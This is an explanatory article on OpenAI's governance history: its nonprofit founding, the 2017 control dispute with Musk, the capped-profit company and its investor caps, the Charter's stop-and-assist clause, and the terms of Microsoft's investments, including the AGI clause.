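# OpenAI's nonprofit control, its capped-profit company and the pressure to ship products

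## What was OpenAI founded to do, and why did it take investors?

OpenAI is the American artificial-intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a charity funded by donations. In 2019 it started taking money from investors through a subsidiary that capped their payouts, and in October 2025 it replaced that subsidiary with a company that issues ordinary shares. The original charity ("the nonprofit"), now called the OpenAI Foundation, has kept formal control of the business throughout. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

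People disagree about how much the nonprofit's control matters. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, OpenAI's legal home, cleared the company's 2025 restructuring. She said in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the new structure must put safety and security first. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared the legal forms of the leading AI companies and concluded that all of them, including OpenAI, ultimately settle conflicts in favour of financial interest.

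### The founding

In June 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, a plan for an AI lab. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's list of exhibits from the trial of Musk's later lawsuit, summarises the plan. The lab would start with seven to ten researchers. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when it was not obvious what would be good for the world. Musk agreed to all of it. Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a prominent machine-learning researcher, became the other two main founders.

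The founders were worried about Google, which owned the rival lab DeepMind. In a January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers listed as undisputed their conclusion that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. They wrote in the founding papers that the nonprofit would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit and that it did not exist for anyone's private gain. Altman also planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the lab released anything that might endanger humanity. Musk already had doubts about the nonprofit structure. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it.

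The public announcement presented the lab's nonprofit status as an advantage. OpenAI (2015) wrote that a lab "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" could concentrate on human benefit, publish its research and share any patents. Altman and Musk were co-chairs. Their backers, including the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel and the cloud-computing firm Amazon Web Services, had together committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

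Far less than that seems to have arrived. By the court's count, Musk gave about $38 million, made up of quarterly instalments of $5 million during 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent up to 2020. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts the total at $44 million. But according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), Musk accepted the lower figure on the witness stand, while insisting that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation. He gave by far the most cash. Brockman's notes of a November 2017 meeting, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record Musk complaining that he had not expected to supply 70% of it and that other people named on the website had given nothing. If he was right about the share, donors had provided tens of millions of dollars in two years.

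### Why donations fell behind

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large clusters of computers were worth having, but that powerful ideas came from top researchers. By June 2017 he was writing that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly.

Previously, a lab with more chips could run more experiments at once but could not finish a single large one any sooner, so a university group could keep pace with Google. New methods let hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which researchers train AI systems) share a single experiment, so labs could run one a hundred times larger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. OpenAI was facing this growing need for computing power in its own project, a program that played the video game Dota 2. Each experiment on the simple one-against-one version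 used more than a thousand processor cores, and Sutskever expected the full five-against-five game to need experiments at least ten times larger.

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI had 600 GPUs and needed 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. That is close to a full year of Musk's instalments. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000. Hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year after that, though he believed that AGI could ultimately cost less than $10 billion in hardware. Staff were another expense. Sutskever wanted to grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020, and Brockman wrote in early 2018 that when OpenAI lost people, it was nearly always over pay.

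The lab was not running out of money. In notes from November 2017, Brockman estimated that it would need no more than $150 million for 2018 and wrote that more money would not, at that moment, speed up the work. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough for about two years, even with aggressive growth. The founders wanted investors to cover the future costs they expected from trying to match Google. A lab with smaller ambitions could probably have continued on donations. Brockman also told Musk in January 2018 that he had found wealthy people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

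### The quarrel over control

All four founders considered a for-profit arm in 2017. According to Brockman, Musk said in July that the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. Musk's lawyers later quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI replied by publishing fuller notes of the call, which record Musk asking how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp", meaning a company with a public purpose or an ordinary one. OpenAI chose what to publish and had a case to win, but the longer passage weakens the lawyers' use of the quotation.

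The hard question was who would run the new company. In August Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the lab, reported that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand, an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying". That month he also told his money manager to keep withholding the quarterly $5 million.

By September the two researchers had nonetheless drafted a share table that gave Musk 51.2% and each of the other three founders about 11%. Musk asked for the right to appoint four directors, with one seat for each of the other founders. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. He also wanted to be chief executive, according to OpenAI, and on 15 September his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose.

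Five days later Brockman and Sutskever backed out in an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever his intentions. He had argued that their freedom to leave would restrain him. They answered that leaving would change little once the company was truly on track to AGI, because the company would then matter more than any individual. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and admitted that the thought of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

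Musk and Altman explained the break differently at the 2026 trial. Musk testified that the others had gone back on an agreement because they wanted as many of the shares as possible. Altman said the co-founders thought no one person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand* (2026). He also recalled Musk musing that control might pass to Musk's children, as reported in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The 2017 emails support Altman's account of what the quarrel was about, since control comes up in them repeatedly, but they don't establish whether Musk would have let his control lapse.

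Brockman's private notes from 2017 suggest that he was interested in money. In September he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, and in November he wrote that it would be nice to be making the billions. He also wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they formed a "b-corp" three months later "then it was a lie". He and Altman had been assuring Musk of that commitment. Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought the notes could be read as evidence of an intent to deceive. OpenAI says Brockman was weighing specific terms from Musk, including extra board seats and a promise not to quit, which he and Sutskever never accepted. The court did not have to decide between these readings because it dismissed the suit as filed too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

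Over the winter the founders looked for other ways to get the money. They considered selling digital tokens to the public to raise $10 billion, then dropped the idea. Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, with an initial budget of $1 billion. The team did not want to work there, and Sutskever had already warned in September that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and on 20 February he resigned from the board, though he kept paying the rent until 2020. In December 2018 he told his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed billions a year.

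In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that would pay investors and employees a capped return. It said it was doing this because it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and talented people.

### The Charter

Before any of those investors arrived, OpenAI published its principles in the 2018 Charter. It declares there that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. It also expects to need substantial resources. The computing bill became unavoidable because OpenAI believed that policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient, and that it therefore had to be at the cutting edge of AI itself.

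In the most unusual clause, OpenAI said it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. It feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. The clause doesn't name anyone to decide whether a rival qualifies or what its chances are, so in practice OpenAI would be judging its own competitors.

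When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in 2019, it repeated that it would merge with such an organisation even if investors got nothing. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles omits this promise. The Charter remained on OpenAI's website afterwards with the clause intact. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission.

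### What a charity's board owes, and to whom

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to manage something for someone else's benefit. A charity has no shareholders to whom its directors could owe this duty. In the California memorandum, OpenAI accepted that the nonprofit's directors owe it to the nonprofit, to the mission and to the public beneficiaries. They must put the mission ahead of private interests (the duty of loyalty) and inform themselves properly before they decide (the duty of care).

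OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", in the Delaware Department of Justice's words, and they cannot supervise anyone. Delaware law makes the attorney general their representative. California's attorney general also has authority because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. Under the California statute cited in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charitable Trust Doctrine*, a charity that accepts a contribution creates a charitable trust, with a duty over how it uses the money. Someone has to be able to enforce that duty long after the donors have lost interest or died. Donors themselves have a less certain right to sue. Gonzalez Rogers let Musk proceed as a donor, but the jury found that he was late, which left open the wider question of when donors can sue.

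In an ordinary company, by contrast, directors may consider the interests of workers, customers or the public only so far as this also advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a briefing on Delaware law by the law firm Cooley.

In 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company with shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' returns, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute does not rank the three. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of that benefit, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. To sue, they must hold at least 2% of the shares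 or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

Courts also give the directors of a PBC wide discretion. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Nathan Cook, ruled on their duties for the first time, in a case where a financing deal let investors raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders complained that the directors had not tested the market properly. Cook dismissed the claims, as *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) explains. Directors of a PBC do not have to seek only the best price for stockholders, and the law protects an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. It also protects a board that leans towards profit, unless the company's own documents bind it more tightly, as OpenAI's do on safety. The directors of a charity cannot choose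 whose interests to serve in this way.

### Main events, 2015–2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2015 | The founders announce OpenAI as a nonprofit | OpenAI |
| September 2017 | Talks with Musk about a for-profit arm collapse | OpenAI |
| 20 February 2018 | Musk resigns from the board | *Musk v. Altman* |
| 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter | Euronews |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces the capped-profit company | OpenAI |
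| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion | *Musk v. Altman* |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests a further $2 billion | *Musk v. Altman* |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | *Musk v. Altman* |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest a further $10 billion | *Musk v. Altman* |
| November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman, who returns within days | The Next Web; AP |
| August 2024 | Musk files the federal lawsuit | *Musk v. Altman* |
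| 9 October 2024 | Delaware's attorney general opens a review of OpenAI's restructuring plan | Delaware Department of Justice |
| 28 October 2025 | The business becomes a PBC under the nonprofit's control | Delaware Department of Justice |
| April 2026 | OpenAI issues new principles without the stop-and-assist promise | Euronews |
| 18 May 2026 | The court dismisses Musk's claims | AP |
| 29 July 2026 | A Delaware court rules for the first time on the duties of PBC directors | Simmerman and colleagues |

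## How was the capped-profit company meant to work?

OpenAI registered its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, in Delaware in September 2018, about six months before announcing it. According to the counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed against Musk, the board was looking that year for a way to attract $10 billion, which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought developing AGI would cost. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had received only about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020, or 1.3% of that sum.

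The founders wanted investors' money but did not want investors to run the company or own most of what AGI might earn. So they gave the nonprofit control and limited what each investor could receive.

### Who was in charge

A limited partnership has a general partner, which manages the business, and limited partners, which share in the profits but don't manage the business. OpenAI LP's general partner was the nonprofit, and its limited partners were the employees and the investors. The first investors included the venture-capital firm Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, who elect its directors, OpenAI's investors had no voting rights over management decisions, as Fortune (2025) reported.

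Most of OpenAI's staff, around 100 people, now worked for the partnership. The nonprofit ran some educational programmes and policy initiatives, and it governed the partnership through a wholly owned company, OpenAI GP LLC. In January 2023 OpenAI converted the partnership into a limited liability company, OpenAI OpCo. The nonprofit still controlled the business through OpenAI GP LLC.

Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. OpenAI put this warning in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork. Aestas (2023), a company through which employees held stakes, told its members in its own agreement that it might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could put all its cash into research without owing them anything. People who signed these terms would have had little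 ground for complaint if the board held back a lucrative product or carried out the Charter's promise to stop competing and help a safer rival.

In a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers and former OpenAI staff, argued that this arrangement gave the public unusually strong protection. The campaigners said that the company had taken on the charity's duty by contract, and that the nonprofit had full power to manage the company, so its directors could make sure the company honoured that duty. The attorneys general could then oversee the company through those directors. The campaigners also noted OpenAI's commitment that AGI, once developed, would belong to the nonprofit. They opposed OpenAI's plan to replace this structure, and they relied on the passages of the operating agreement that OpenAI had published, because the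 full agreement was not public.

All of this depended on the nonprofit's directors, some of whom stood to make money from the company. OpenAI therefore adopted two rules in 2019. The first was that only a minority of the directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time. The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could have had stakes. The second was that only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, which OpenAI said included any decision to pay out money to investors or employees.

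The rules dealt with the most obvious conflict, but OpenAI did not explain who would decide whether a choice was a conflict. Payouts clearly were, but a board might easily treat a product's launch date as ordinary business, even though an early launch could suit investors better than the mission. The test for who could vote was also purely financial. Sutskever said in 2023 that Altman had no equity while the other founders did. The announced rule would therefore let Altman vote on conflicts between investors and the mission, even though, as chief executive, he had to raise money from those investors.

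### What an investor could earn

The payout rule is simple. If an investor puts in a sum *I* and negotiates a cap multiple *m*, then

**payout = the investor's share of the profits, or *m* × *I*, whichever is smaller.**

Anything above *m* × *I* goes to the nonprofit. OpenAI set *m* at 100 for its first round, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, an example in both TechCrunch and the Capitalisn't podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?* If the investor's share of the profits came to $400 million, the investor would keep it all. If it came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

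In a Stanford eCorner talk, *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Sutskever compared the capped-profit structure to a bond. An ordinary company owes its shareholders part of its profits for as long as it exists, but OpenAI's obligation was finite. Once the company had paid off its investors and employees, it would become a nonprofit again. He thought this could conceivably happen around the time computers became capable enough to disrupt the economy on a large scale, and that the change would then be very beneficial.

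The comparison helps explain the size of the debt but is misleading about the risk. A borrower who misses a bond payment is in default, whereas OpenAI could pay its investors nothing for decades without breaking its agreements. Investors took the kind of risk that shareholders take, but they had no votes and their returns were capped.

OpenAI said the 100x cap was "commensurate with the risks in front of us". If an investor expects either to collect the full cap or to lose everything, a 100x cap breaks even when the chance of success is 1 in 100, ignoring the years of waiting. With a 10x cap, the chance would have to be 1 in 10. So investors who thought AGI was unlikely had reason to insist on a high cap, and OpenAI could expect to offer a lower one as it made progress and the odds improved.

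OpenAI also could not afford to offer 100x for long. If it had raised the whole $10 billion on those terms, investors would have been entitled to as much as $1 trillion before all further profit went to the nonprofit. At a multiple of 5, they would have been entitled to at most $50 billion. The nonprofit's prospects therefore depended less on the 100x cap than on the caps OpenAI would agree with later investors, who brought far more money.

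### How employees were paid

Silicon Valley companies usually attract staff with shares or options to buy them. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI instead offered "profit participation units", which entitled employees to part of the company's future profits. Employees' returns also had caps, and according to Sutskever, people who joined earlier had higher caps, much as early employees of an ordinary startup get a better deal for taking a bigger risk.

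The Aestas agreement gives an idea of the terms by 2023. Unless the company agreed otherwise, employees earned a quarter of their units after one year and the rest in monthly portions over the next three years. They could not sell or transfer their units without the company's consent. Those who left could not require the company to buy them out. If they did not sign a general release of legal claims against the company within 60 days, the company would cancel their units, including those they had already earned.

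An employee's stake was worth something only if the company became profitable or allowed a sale, so staff had a strong personal interest in growth and in staying on good terms with management. They had signed an agreement that the Charter came first. This limited what they could demand from OpenAI, but they could still hope that their units would become valuable.

### How the cap changed

OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would negotiate the cap separately with each limited partner and that it expected lower multiples in future rounds. The multiples seem to have fallen at first. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. The post objects to the phrase "capped-profit company" and instead describes OpenAI as a company that tends to negotiate profit caps with investors. The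 correction is fair, because no single cap applied to the whole company and the announcement did not commit OpenAI to any maximum for later rounds.

The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would instead rise by 20% a year from 2025. According to the same forum post, The Information, a technology news site, also reported this change, and OpenAI had not acknowledged it.

A yearly rise of 20% compounds quickly. After *n* rises, a cap that began at 100x stands at 100 × 1.2ⁿ:

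| Number of annual rises | Cap multiple | Most that a $10 million investment could return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100x | $1 billion |
| 5 | about 250x | $2.5 billion |
| 10 | about 620x | $6.2 billion |
| 20 | about 3,830x | $38 billion |

After ten years, then, the investor in the earlier example could keep up to $5.2 billion that would originally have gone to the nonprofit.

If the reports were right, the change also made OpenAI's equity much less like the bond Sutskever had compared it to, because an obligation that can grow by 20% a year has no fixed size. An investor whose returns were still below the cap in 2025, and then grew by less than 20% a year, would never reach it.

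Under a fixed cap, investors can get at most $1 billion whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, so they lose by waiting and have a reason to press for early profits. Raising the cap by 20% a year compensates them for waiting, but the extra money comes out of the nonprofit's share, and 20% is a generous rate.

OpenAI had kept the right to make such changes. In 2019 it wrote that it might update the structure "as the world changes" and promised only that its commitment to the mission would stay the same. In April 2025 it told the court that the capped-profit structure was still in place. The restructuring that October left shareholders with uncapped returns, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Any annual rise in the cap therefore had less than a year to take effect.

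### Was the cap too high to matter?

Critics said from the first day that the cap was too high. TechCrunch reported concerns that the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested that OpenAI might have achieved many of the same goals with a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment. It also asked how OpenAI now differed from the large corporations it had contrasted itself with. The news site the Observer wrote that the cap was so high that it might as well not exist. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) quotes that remark in its account of OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins.

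OpenAI answered that, if it succeeded, it expected to generate orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff, so even a 100x cap would leave most of the value to the nonprofit. It also said it needed the money for computing, which Sutskever repeated on Reddit that day.

The two sides were imagining different futures. If OpenAI built AGI and earned trillions, the first investors could receive at most $1 billion for every $10 million they had put in, which would be a small part of the total. If it became a very successful technology company instead and returned 15 or 30 times their money, none of their share of the profits would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch's lower multiples would have given the nonprofit something in at least some of those cases. But TechCrunch also thought that AGI was nowhere near, and investors who agreed would have found 10x too low a return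 for the risk.

Later events suggest that the cap was easier to reach than it had looked. By 2025 OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, so a stake bought when the company was worth $3 billion or less would have grown about a hundredfold, before accounting for dilution by later investors. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* argues that the investors who reportedly wanted the caps removed would have had little reason to object to them if they had seen no appreciable chance of reaching them. This is good evidence that the caps had some value to the nonprofit by 2025, but it doesn't show how much, since investors may also have disliked a complicated structure that was hard to price.

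Musk had declined an offer of equity in the new company. He testified in 2026 that capped investments in a charity's subsidiary were consistent with the charity's mission unless the limits were so high that they allowed unlimited profits, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

### What a cap does to incentives

Even a well-chosen cap mainly changes who receives very large profits. It has much less effect on what investors want before their returns reach the cap. An investor who put in $10 million at 100x could receive up to $1 billion. If a cautious plan would eventually return $200 million and a faster one $500 million, both returns are below that limit, so the investor has the same reason to prefer the faster plan as a shareholder in any other company.

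An investor who has almost reached the $1 billion cap, however, has little more to gain from an aggressive plan and a lot to lose if it goes wrong, so they might well prefer caution. Very few investors will ever get that close to a 100x cap, but many more could get close to a 5x cap. Low caps would therefore have done more to make investors cautious than the 100x cap could, and a cap that rises every year keeps raising the return at which they would lose interest in further growth.

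Because the nonprofit would receive all profits above the caps, it had more to gain financially from an enormous success than anyone else. Its directors were bound to the mission and could have decided that slower growth was better for humanity. But if they believed the nonprofit would spend the money well, those potential profits also gave them a reason to want the company to grow.

Investors could not vote for the faster plan, but OpenAI's need for money still created pressure to choose it. OpenAI could not raise all it needed in one round, and the next investors it approached would want to see growth. The nonprofit could refuse their money, but then it would have to go without the computers that the money would buy.

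In 2019 OpenAI did not expect to have to sell anything soon. It wrote that it could build the most value by concentrating on new AI technologies, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only once it had created safe AGI. Investors would wait for profits, and the caps would determine how those profits were divided. The plan made sense if OpenAI could raise enough money to reach AGI without customers.

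OpenAI's bills rose quickly. GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. By then, OpenAI had raised $1 billion from Microsoft in a deal that also supplied the computing power. OpenAI had not yet built AGI in August 2021, when it gave developers and institutional users access to Codex, a model that turned plain-language instructions into computer code.

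## What did Microsoft get for its money?

Microsoft knew OpenAI long before it invested, and for a time it wasn't very interested. In 2016 it promised the lab $50 million worth of computing over three years, and OpenAI moved its research from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's, Azure. In 2017 Altman asked for much more computing to train the Dota 2 program. A Microsoft cloud executive told Satya Nadella, the chief executive, that the cost made the idea a "non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead. In January 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". The technology news site GeekWire found these exchanges among more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. Musk's lawyers chose many of them to support his case, so the picture is partial.

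Scott changed his mind because of Google. In June 2019 he and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment. In their memo, described in GeekWire's coverage of the trial, they warned that Microsoft had fallen behind Google and was "scrambling to replicate" its results. OpenAI had experienced researchers Microsoft lacked. Scott also wanted a demanding customer that could help Microsoft learn what infrastructure AI would need. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, would have preferred the company to build its own AI.

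### The investments

Judge Gonzalez Rogers set out the main terms in her January 2026 order, which FindLaw published online as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She took them from the contracts and sworn testimony, and listed them as undisputed.

| Date | Investment | Most that Microsoft could receive | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Microsoft builds a supercomputer and becomes the exclusive cloud supplier; it gets an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one model |
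| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | More supercomputing capacity; wider commercial rights |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | More supercomputing capacity; wider rights to the technology |
| Late 2024 | $750 million | Not given | Not given |

Microsoft's cap fell from 20 times its investment in 2019 to 6 times in 2021 and 2023. This fits Altman's 2021 remark that caps were down to single digits. The 2023 contract confirms the 20% annual rise in the cap that the press had reported, at least for Microsoft's largest investment.

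The first three limits add up to $92 billion. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the company's board the same figure in January 2023 as the projected return on its investments, according to GeekWire. The figure looks like the contractual maximum, though Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls it a target. Nadella told the jury that the return could just as easily have been zero.

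The nonprofit would share in the residual profits only after the whole partnership reached its cap, which an OpenAI representative testified was "north of $250 billion". In July 2019 Hood wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make its real money by selling Azure.

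The split between cash and computing comes from press reports, because Gonzalez Rogers did not divide the investments that way. Fortune (2019) described the first $1 billion as cash, some of which might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases. Two people familiar with the 2023 deal told Fortune (2023) that much of its value would come as Azure computing, as with the previous investment. The split mattered less because OpenAI had agreed to use Microsoft as its only cloud supplier, so any cash it spent on cloud computing went back to Microsoft. One of Fortune's sources said that Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it reached its cap.

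The licences also worked against OpenAI's founding aims. During the exclusive year under the 2019 contract, OpenAI could not release the licensed model as open source. When Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020, Musk wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open". Brockman had told Fortune in 2019 that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to, and that the licences existed to pay for AGI.

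### The AGI clause

In a July 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus". It intended instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins with that announcement.

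Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms did not cover AGI, as OpenAI explained on a web page quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The nonprofit could therefore sell the early technology to pay for research without giving Microsoft the rights to AGI.

The two companies needed a definition of AGI. Their 36-page contract from 2019, which became public at the trial, defines it in almost the same words as the Charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). People could disagree for years about whether a system met that definition by outperforming humans at "most" economically valuable work.

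The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The report relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold could be many years away. Microsoft's own limits came to $92 billion, so if the report was right, the board could hardly use the clause to cut Microsoft off until OpenAI was capable of paying it in full.

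Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was still worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. They also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" (Microsoft, 2025).

The second change weakened the clause more than the panel did, because Microsoft could have kept using OpenAI's models, including AGI, after a verified declaration. The declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access was due to run out in 2030 anyway.

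The remaining parts of the clause lasted six months. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and agreed that OpenAI would keep paying a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. OpenAI had once committed to AGI belonging to the nonprofit, but Microsoft now has a licence to the models OpenAI builds until 2032, including any considered AGI.

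### What Microsoft gained and gave up in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft exchanged its capped claims for ordinary, uncapped ownership. It received about 27% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. The stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, had estimated OpenAI's value at $122–177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, had estimated it at $353 billion. A lower valuation would have favoured Microsoft, because its capped claim would have made up a larger share of the company's value.

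OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, almost twice the value of Microsoft's stake. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it take on OpenAI's new computing work before OpenAI could go to another supplier. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to keep its models within limits on computing power, though these were far above what the leading models of the time required.

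Developers who wanted OpenAI's models through its programming interface still had to use Azure. This requirement became awkward in February 2026, when Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The deal would also make Amazon's cloud the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. When OpenAI announced new investors that month, it published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the terms between them had not changed. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

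The April amendment settled the matter largely in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, although they normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, and OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft are now limited. The companies did not announce the figures, but a source told CNBC that OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue, as Quartz (2026) reported, and The Information put the limit at $38 billion.

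### Influence without a board seat

Ordinary investors in the capped-profit company had no say in how it was run, but Microsoft could block its biggest decisions. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners and any merger or dissolution needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the capital. Microsoft's share of that capital was 85%, and at one point 98%, which gave it an effective veto.

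Microsoft could now refuse to approve a merger, which could have stopped OpenAI from keeping its promise to merge with a safer rival that was close to AGI. The nonprofit could have replied that every investor had agreed that the Charter came first, but it relied on Microsoft for its computers.

Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" and had never rejected a request for approval. That is some evidence of restraint, but it doesn't rule out influence, since OpenAI had little reason to ask for something it expected Microsoft to refuse. The veto mattered in 2025 because, as Wetter agreed, it covered OpenAI's restructuring, which OpenAI needed to complete to secure a large investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank.

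OpenAI's need for the next investment also gave Microsoft leverage. While negotiating the 2021 deal, Altman told Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can" and hoped they would be enthusiastic about investing soon. In 2022 OpenAI's staff were aiming for $100 million in revenue. Mira Murati, who then ran its applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that employees cited this goal more than any other. She testified that Altman had told her reaching it was important for keeping Microsoft investing. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach the target to justify the next round, of up to $10 billion.

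Murati's account is the clearest evidence that Microsoft's money changed what OpenAI's staff worked on before ChatGPT existed. She took her notes at the time, and OpenAI did expand its sales team and build up its business with large companies. But her account of what Microsoft wanted is second-hand, and Altman may have been blaming Microsoft for a target he wanted anyway.

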